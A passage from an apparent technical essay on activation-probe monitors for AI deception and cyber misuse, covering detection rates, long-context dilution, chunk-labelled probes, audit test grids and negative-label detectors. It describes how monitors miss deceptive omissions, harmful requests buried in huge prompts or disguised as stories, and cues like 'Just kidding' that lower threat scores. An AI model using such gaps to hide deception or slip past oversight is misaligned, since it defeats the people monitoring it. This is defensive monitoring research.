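| Falsification probe | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three probes | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

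At a 2% false-positive rate, the falsification probe caught 21 of 37 deceptive transcripts (56.8%), while the combined detector caught 14 of 39 (35.9%). Even if concealment and equivocation are harder to detect, that can't account for the drop, because the combined test has only two more deceptive transcripts. If the combined detector had caught the same 21 and missed both new ones, it would still have caught 53.8%.

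The way the combined detector works probably explains more of it. The detector raises an alarm if any of its three probes crosses its threshold, so false alarms from all three count towards the same 2% limit. If these alarms never coincided and the probes shared the limit equally, each could have a false-positive rate of only about 0.7%. Some presumably do coincide, but the thresholds still have to be stricter than for one probe alone. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, the falsification probe missed more than four fifths of its cases.

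These results don't include a separate detection rate for concealment, and there were too few examples for one to mean much. Real cases were also scarce in the training data, so Zhang and colleagues added artificial dialogues. They replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probes read its activations rather than those of the agents that wrote the misleading reports. The test therefore shows how well probes can detect deception in a transcript from a second model's activations, but not how Gemini represents a fact it conceals.

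Other comparisons don't suggest that models encode omission separately from other forms of deception. In Natarajan's study, the concealment probe's scores tended to rise and fall with those of the probes for overt lies and partial truths. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and none of the three was consistently best. Training on omissions helped detect false denials of knowledge, but combining all three kinds never gave the best result.

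To show that a monitor misses omissions because of a complement code, researchers would have to find a feature that activates when the model represents itself as having nothing to disclose or as not deceiving anyone. They could then change that feature and check whether the model's report changes. A low score from a deception probe can't show that such a feature exists.

### A harmful request in a million tokens

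Misuse monitors can miss a request because of where it appears, even if the model represents it normally. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in very large amounts of code. They also tested the probes on harmless long prompts, which were built in a similar way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed and its false-positive rate on the harmless prompts.

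| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False positives, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens, which dilutes the harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −1 in a prompt of 900,000, even though the harmful tokens still score 10.

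An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. If 50 harmful tokens each have 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 98% of the total weight in a text with 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only about 5% in a text with 900,000.

The second row of the table is good evidence that the signal for harmful requests was still present in the long attacks. Both linear probes learn their weights in the same way, from short prompts, but the first averages all its scores and the second takes the highest value of a moving average. The second missed 1.7% of long attacks, compared with 99.1% for the first, though each probe also had its own threshold. If the long context had reversed or erased the signal, changing how the scores are combined shouldn't have helped this much.

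Taking the highest value creates the opposite problem, because each harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold at random, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm about 59% of the time. The last probe in the table reduces this risk by averaging within windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average. It worked almost as well as probes trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train.

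Attacks that develop over several messages were harder to detect. The probe with short windows missed 26% of them, although its training data included such conversations. In these attacks, the meaning of a message can depend on earlier ones, as with "See you Friday" after a week of threats. But Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text of the conversations and still missed 21%, so the problem isn't specific to activation monitors.

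### Separating a harmful request from a refusal

A useful misuse monitor should flag a conversation when a user asks for malware and stop flagging it when the model declines. The refusal may mention malware too, so a probe that only detects the topic will keep flagging the conversation.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe is *recurrent*: it updates a small memory at each token, so its score for a token can depend on earlier messages as well as the current activation.

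Its training labels apply to chunks of a conversation. A language model first divides a finished conversation into chunks, each a separate request, action or explanation. A judge, also a language model, then answers a series of questions about each chunk, using the earlier conversation as context. The request for malware is labeled "harmful" and the refusal "harmless". If the judge's possible answers lead to different labels, the chunk gets no label.

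A single label for the whole conversation would mark the refusal as harmful too. With chunk labels, training focuses on the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, so it lowers the scores of the parts of a refusal most likely to set off a false alarm. The refusals give the probe the kind of negative examples that a threat probe needs for "I would never hurt you".

In matched comparisons, the probe was much better at locating harm when trained with chunk labels than with whole-conversation labels. Alfano and colleagues measured this using AUC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 still means guessing. In one training setting, the probe scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the model's replies with chunk labels, compared with 0.641 and 0.614 with whole-conversation labels. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm,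 at 0.958 versus 0.947.

The final probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The researchers set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set, but false alarms on individual chunks still differed. The probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and Kimi flagged 7.2%. The two monitors were close on whole conversations, catching 94.1% and 92.6% of the harmful ones, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred. The probe may also have learned patterns specific to the judge's labelling, since the same process produced both the training and test labels.

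A similar probe without memory caught 83.3% of harmful chunks and flagged 8.7% of harmless ones. Memory may help because the same activation can mean different things in different conversations, or because it smooths out noisy scores.

The probe still responds to the surrounding conversation. It flagged 21.0% of chunks judged harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Some of this difference may be a lingering response to the harmful request. But many of the flagged chunks the researchers inspected seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed, so the actual false-positive rate may be lower.

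### When the monitor learns to ignore a concept

Training can also make a monitor worse at detecting what a model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva's activation oracles, described earlier, got worse at naming a secret word after they were trained on a model that hid it.

In a further test, the oracles read a model that had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. Oracles trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse, so the oracles hadn't simply become worse at reading everything.

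The correct word could still be read from the oracle's internal representation, but from the middle layers onwards it fell in the ranking of possible answers. The oracle often gave a different word with high confidence. The probability of the correct word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23.

They didn't establish why training has this effect. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because a trace of it was in all the activations it trained on but didn't help it answer the training questions. The earlier probe trained only on debt letters had a simpler version of this problem, because the context never varied in its training data.

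This differs from a complement code because the monitored model represents "moon" itself, and an oracle trained on the original model can often name it. Comparing differently trained oracles' answers could reveal this blind spot, but looking for a "no moon" feature wouldn't fix it.

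## How to build and test a monitor for absence and context

The tests of deception and misuse monitors in the previous section didn't look for complement codes, so an audit that covers absence has to borrow some steps from work on other systems. Developers of working monitors have already tried varied test sets and different ways of combining token scores. The search for whatever lowers a monitored feature comes from research on image classifiers, and the interventions come from research on how language models work.

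### Test cases for absence and context

A test set for a threat monitor needs more than threats and ordinary messages. It should cover at least five states of the concept.

| State | Example | Should the alarm go off? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "Pay by Friday or the shop burns" | Yes |
| Denied | "I would never hurt you" | No |
| Suppressed | A recipe request, under standing instructions not to discuss threats | No |
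| Omitted | The model's summary of an extortion letter leaves out the threat | Yes, if the user needs to know |
| Never raised | A weather report | No |

Each state should appear in every context where the monitor will be used, such as debt letters, game chat, role play and long conversations. If all the denials come from polite emails and all the threats from debt letters, a probe can learn to recognise the writing style instead of the difference between a denial and a threat. Five states in four contexts make 20 cells. Mixed messages such as "I would never hurt you, but my brother might" need a cell of their own, because a probe that subtracts evidence of denial from evidence of a threat can miss them. At least one context should appear only in the test data, since a probe's ranking can reverse in a context that was missing from its training data.

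Researchers have tested parts of this design on real monitors. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probes on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. They set thresholds on ordinary traffic without coding requests, then tested the probes only on coding requests. Another tested part is the chunk-level labels used for Beam, which let a refusal count as harmless within a harmful conversation. The full grid of states and contexts, however, is inferred from the failures in earlier sections.

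The results should include an error rate for every cell. Kramár and colleagues combine all their test sets into one weighted error rate, which was 2.64% for the probe they selected and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. The results for individual test sets show much larger errors and differences.

| Test cases | Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
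| Short harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless conversations about security | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe handled known jailbreaks better than Gemini did, but it missed twice as many attacks disguised as stories. The weighted error hides these extra misses because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss.

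A miss rate estimated from a cell with few cases is uncertain. With n independent cases, its standard error is at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 cases and 1.6 points for 1,000. An auditor who can't collect enough cases for 20 cells might concentrate on the ones where a miss would do the most harm.

### Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one

A small neural network trained on the same activations as a linear probe can detect an encoding that the linear probe misses. In the BlueDot classifier, switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe raised the AUC for "country" from chance to nearly 1. This comparison may also work for monitors of deception or misuse, but that is still an inference. The comparison works only if the two probes are otherwise identical.

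A nonlinear probe can outperform a linear one even when the model doesn't use a nonlinear code. In the cyber-misuse results, most of the gap came from how the probes combined the tokens. On attacks with known jailbreaks, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 70.5%, while an attention probe containing a small neural network missed 2.4%. A linear probe that takes the highest moving average missed only 3.0%, with about the same rate of false alarms on ordinary short prompts as the first linear probe. Chance can also produce a gap, because a nonlinear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the random seed used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

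A more basic objection is that a flexible probe may learn the task on its own. Suppose a model stores whether a message is a debt letter and whether it mentions Friday, but never computes whether exactly one of these is true. A neural probe can compute that from the two stored features, so its success wouldn't show that the model represents it. With enough parameters, a probe can also memorise many of its training examples.

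In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. For example, a researcher randomly assigns every word in the vocabulary to group A or B and trains the same kind of probe to predict the group. The model can't have learned these arbitrary groups, so high accuracy has to come from the probe memorising words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a neural probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is 5 points. A linear probe that scores 90% and 60% has a selectivity of 30 points, so the neural probe's higher accuracy on the real task would be weak evidence of a hidden code.

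Random labels test for memorisation, but the probe may still have computed a combination of real features itself. To check that the model uses the combination, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change, as in the analysis of the BlueDot classifier.

The objection matters less to someone who only wants a reliable alarm. A nonlinear probe that catches more threats in new contexts at the same false-positive rate is useful even if it does some of the computing itself. A small gap between the two probes doesn't show that a monitor is reliable, because both can learn the same misleading cue from their training data.

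### Finding what lowers the score

An auditor could adapt Hesse and colleagues' search for least-activating patches to text by scoring a large, varied collection of passages and reading those with the lowest scores. The auditor should use scores from before any step that sets negative values to zero.

The next step is to add candidate sentences to messages that already score high. A control sentence of the same length serves the same purpose as the random patch. If "Just kidding" lowers the threat score by 3 and "It is Tuesday" lowers it by 0.2, the probe's score encodes the absence of joking. This may be reasonable, since people joke, but it also lets an attacker lower the score easily. Searching in both directions matters because a cue can act through a signal nobody checked, as when the skin-lesion classifier kept using the coloured patches through its other output.

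An auditor also needs to find features that rise when the monitored one falls. Matched pairs help here: one message makes a threat, and the other denies it in nearly the same words. Many features will rise on the denial only because it contains "not". Pairs about a harmless subject, such as a parcel that did or didn't arrive, can filter these out:

specific rise = (threat denied − threat made) − (parcel denied − parcel confirmed)

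A feature's specific rise is its rise on the threat pairs minus its rise on the parcel pairs. A general negation feature that rises by 2 on both has a specific rise of 0. A "no threat" feature that rises by 2 on the threat pairs and by 0 on the parcel pairs has a specific rise of 2. If this feature represents a judgment that there is no threat, and not just the absence of threats from the text, it should also stay low on weather reports.

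The auditor can then test whether the feature affects behaviour by raising or lowering it and comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. If the model's behaviour changes while the monitor's score stays the same, the monitor is missing something that affects behaviour. If only the score changes, the feature may be a by-product that the model doesn't use.

When two directions overlap, the auditor can hold the monitored reading constant. For a candidate direction v and a monitored direction u of length 1, this means using

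v′ = v − (v · u)u,

which is at right angles to u. Suppose "calm" and "desperate" both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.5. Then v′ is "calm" plus half of "desperate". Subtracting v′ removes calm without changing the reading for desperation at that layer, although later layers may still respond. If blackmail became more common anyway, low calm would have an effect of its own. The experiments on Claude's emotion vectors show that interventions of this kind are practical in a large model, but using them to audit a monitor is untested.

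### Choosing layers and tokens

Tests of monitors give good support for the choice of tokens, since taking the highest average over short windows helped probes detect attacks they had missed in long prompts. The evidence for reading several layers is more indirect. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer near the middle of Gemini, so they didn't test what a second would add. But in Claude, emotion vectors didn't distinguish denial from affirmation in early layers and did in later ones, while a word that Claude was told to think about had faded by the final layer.

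An auditor could train probes at an early, a middle and a late layer and compare them cell by cell. An additional layer is worth keeping if it catches cases the others miss without raising total false alarms. Adding layers won't fix every failure, because the truth probes that reversed in long conversations reversed in both middle and late layers.

### Sparse autoencoders with negative values

Most SAE latents can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to represent an axis with two ends. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) allows negative values. The common TopK design keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the k values furthest from zero, with their signs. With k = 2 and values of 3, −5, 1 and 0.5, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

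In one example, a single AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Across four language models, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations more accurately than two standard designs. It was also slightly better for steering. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering raised a safety benchmark score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK, and AbsTopK reduced general knowledge slightly less.

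In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found a less favourable trade-off. They trained each design several times to see whether it learned the same latents each time. The table shows their results on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, an image model. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs.

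| Model | Design | Similarity between runs | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.836 | 0.217 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.862 | 0.235 |

AbsTopK was more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately, whereas on artificial data it had done better on both measures. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict with earlier results. Stability is useful for a monitor because an operator who retrains the SAE would like to find the same latent again. The latent's sign can still flip between runs, so the operator would have to check which sign means "threat" each time.

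A latent with two ends doesn't necessarily represent a concept and its absence. Zhu and colleagues write that AbsTopK's latents can encode a concept's "negation or semantic opposition", but negation and opposition are different. "Woman" is the opposite of "man" on one axis, while a sentence about the weather mentions neither. If a latent's positive end represents threats, its negative end might represent affection. "I love you" would then have a strongly negative value, while "This letter contains no threat" could be near zero or even positive. Zero is also ambiguous, because AbsTopK sets a value to zero whenever k others are further from zero.

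An operator can test whether the lower end of a latent encodes a concept's complement by comparing the latent's values on denials, affectionate messages and weather reports. If only the denials have negative values, a complement code is plausible. Nelson and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite vectors, so a latent whose vector is almost opposite to the monitored one is also a natural candidate for encoding the complement. Neither paper tests its latents as safety monitors.

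### Detectors that use an explicit complement

Image recognition has several working detectors that use explicit evidence against a concept to spot photographs that belong to none of the classes a system knows. Another method, MCM, relies only on evidence of presence. It uses CLIP to compare each photograph with the names of the known classes and rejects the photograph if no name stands out. It fails when an unfamiliar object resembles a known one.

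Adding the word "no" to CLIP's descriptions doesn't help much, for the reasons described earlier. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a second text encoder for descriptions such as "a photo without a dog". CLIPN finds the best-matching class, then checks whether the photograph better fits that class's ordinary description or its "no" description.

One difficulty is that "a photo without a dog" is true of almost every photograph. When training CLIPN, Wang and colleagues treat the negation of a photograph's own caption as false and the negations of other captions as true. This rule gives the wrong answer when two photographs in the same batch show dogs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) points out that the extra training also takes a lot of computation. Once trained, though,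 CLIPN can work in many domains without further training.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, avoid the word "no" altogether. Their method, NegLabel, collects thousands of words for other things and computes

score = match with known names / (match with known names + match with other words).

Suppose a photograph shows an unfamiliar fish, and its matches with the known names add up to 3, of which 2.9 comes from "electric ray". MCM's score is 2.9/3 = 0.97, so it accepts the photograph. If the other words add 9, NegLabel's score is 3/12 = 0.25, and it can reject the photograph. This resembles how language models turn "not gas" into "solid", because both use positive alternatives to represent what something is not.

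Later methods mostly improve the list of alternatives. CSP expands it, and AdaNeg adds information from unfamiliar images encountered during use. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterNeg, which chooses words by their distance from images of the known classes and also turns unfamiliar images into new entries. The table shows the paper's comparison on four standard sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that wrongly reject 5% of familiar images.

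| Method | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% |
| CLIPN | 31.1% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% |
| AdaNeg | 18.9% |
| CSP | 17.5% |
| InterNeg | 14.0% |

Better word selection alone lowered the miss rate only from 25.4% to 24.1%. Most of the rest of InterNeg's gain came from the entries it added during use. On images close to the known classes, InterNeg still missed 65.4%, compared with 69.5% for NegLabel and 79.0% for MCM.

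Another weakness is that some of the "other" words fit the known classes. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much these words contribute to the total and subtracts that amount. This lowered NegLabel's miss rate from 25.4% to 22.4%, a smaller gain than those of CSP, AdaNeg and InterNeg, which the paper's comparison omits. *NegRefine* (2025) also refines the negative labels, and *NegAS* (2026) applies them to finding objects within images. *NegAS* discards words that are too similar to the known classes, such as "school bus".

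Discarding words similar to the known classes can weaken a detector, because the nearest alternatives are often the ones it needs. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that ImageNet had filed under the wrong class and that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but was labelled "electric ray". Averaged over eight image-text models, the best methods without negative words missed 77.8% of these photographs. NegLabel with dictionary words chosen to be far from the known classes missed 74.6%. When a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each known class instead, the miss rate fell to 58.6%. With the correct names on the list, it was 13.8%.

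The image-text models could therefore recognise most of these objects, but the lists didn't include them. By analogy, a threat monitor's complement should include close alternatives to threats, such as jokes, film quotes and denials, because unrelated text such as weather reports would be of little use. The monitor should also report the evidence for a threat separately, because a joke in a threatening message could lower a score that only measures the threat's share of the evidence.

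### What extra detectors cost

Each additional detector can catch threats that the others miss, but it also adds false alarms. If five independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmless cases that set off at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

For the combined false-positive rate to stay at 1%, each of the five detectors needs a rate of about 0.2%. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so five detectors with a rate of 1% each could have a combined rate anywhere from 1%, if their false alarms always coincide, to 5%, if they never do. An operator can measure the combined rate by running all five on the same harmless messages. This takes a lot of data, because at a rate of 0.2%, a thousand messages would produce only about two false alarms per detector.

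A stricter threshold also misses more threats. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless messages and 3 for threats. It catches 75% of threats at a false-positive rate of 1% but only 55% at 0.2%. The extra detectors more than make up for this if they catch many of the threats the first one misses. If four of the five detectors respond to the same cue, the operator lowers each detector's catch rate by 20 percentage points and gains very little in return.

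Another option is to keep each detector at a 1% false-positive rate and send every alarm to a text monitor, which would then read about 4.9% of harmless messages. If it wrongly confirmed 14.1% of those, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged short harmless security questions, the final false-positive rate would be about 0.7%. A detector that catches 75% of threats, followed by a text monitor that confirms 91% of them, catches 68% overall if their errors are independent. A strict threshold catches 55%, so the text monitor has to confirm at least 73% of the real threats it receives for this option to catch more.

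Such a system can be inexpensive to run. The two-stage check by Kramár and colleagues, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text monitor, had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in their estimates was large.

A text monitor can also dismiss a correct alarm when the evidence is only in the activations, as may be the case when a model falsely says "I don't know". A better second stage for such alarms would be to question the model further or test its knowledge directly.

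The operator could also send the text monitor a random 1% of the messages that score low on every detector, to look for threats the detectors missed. If the detectors missed 100 threats in a million messages, the sample would contain about one of them. Sampling could therefore reveal a kind of threat that the detectors miss frequently, but it would often miss rarer kinds.
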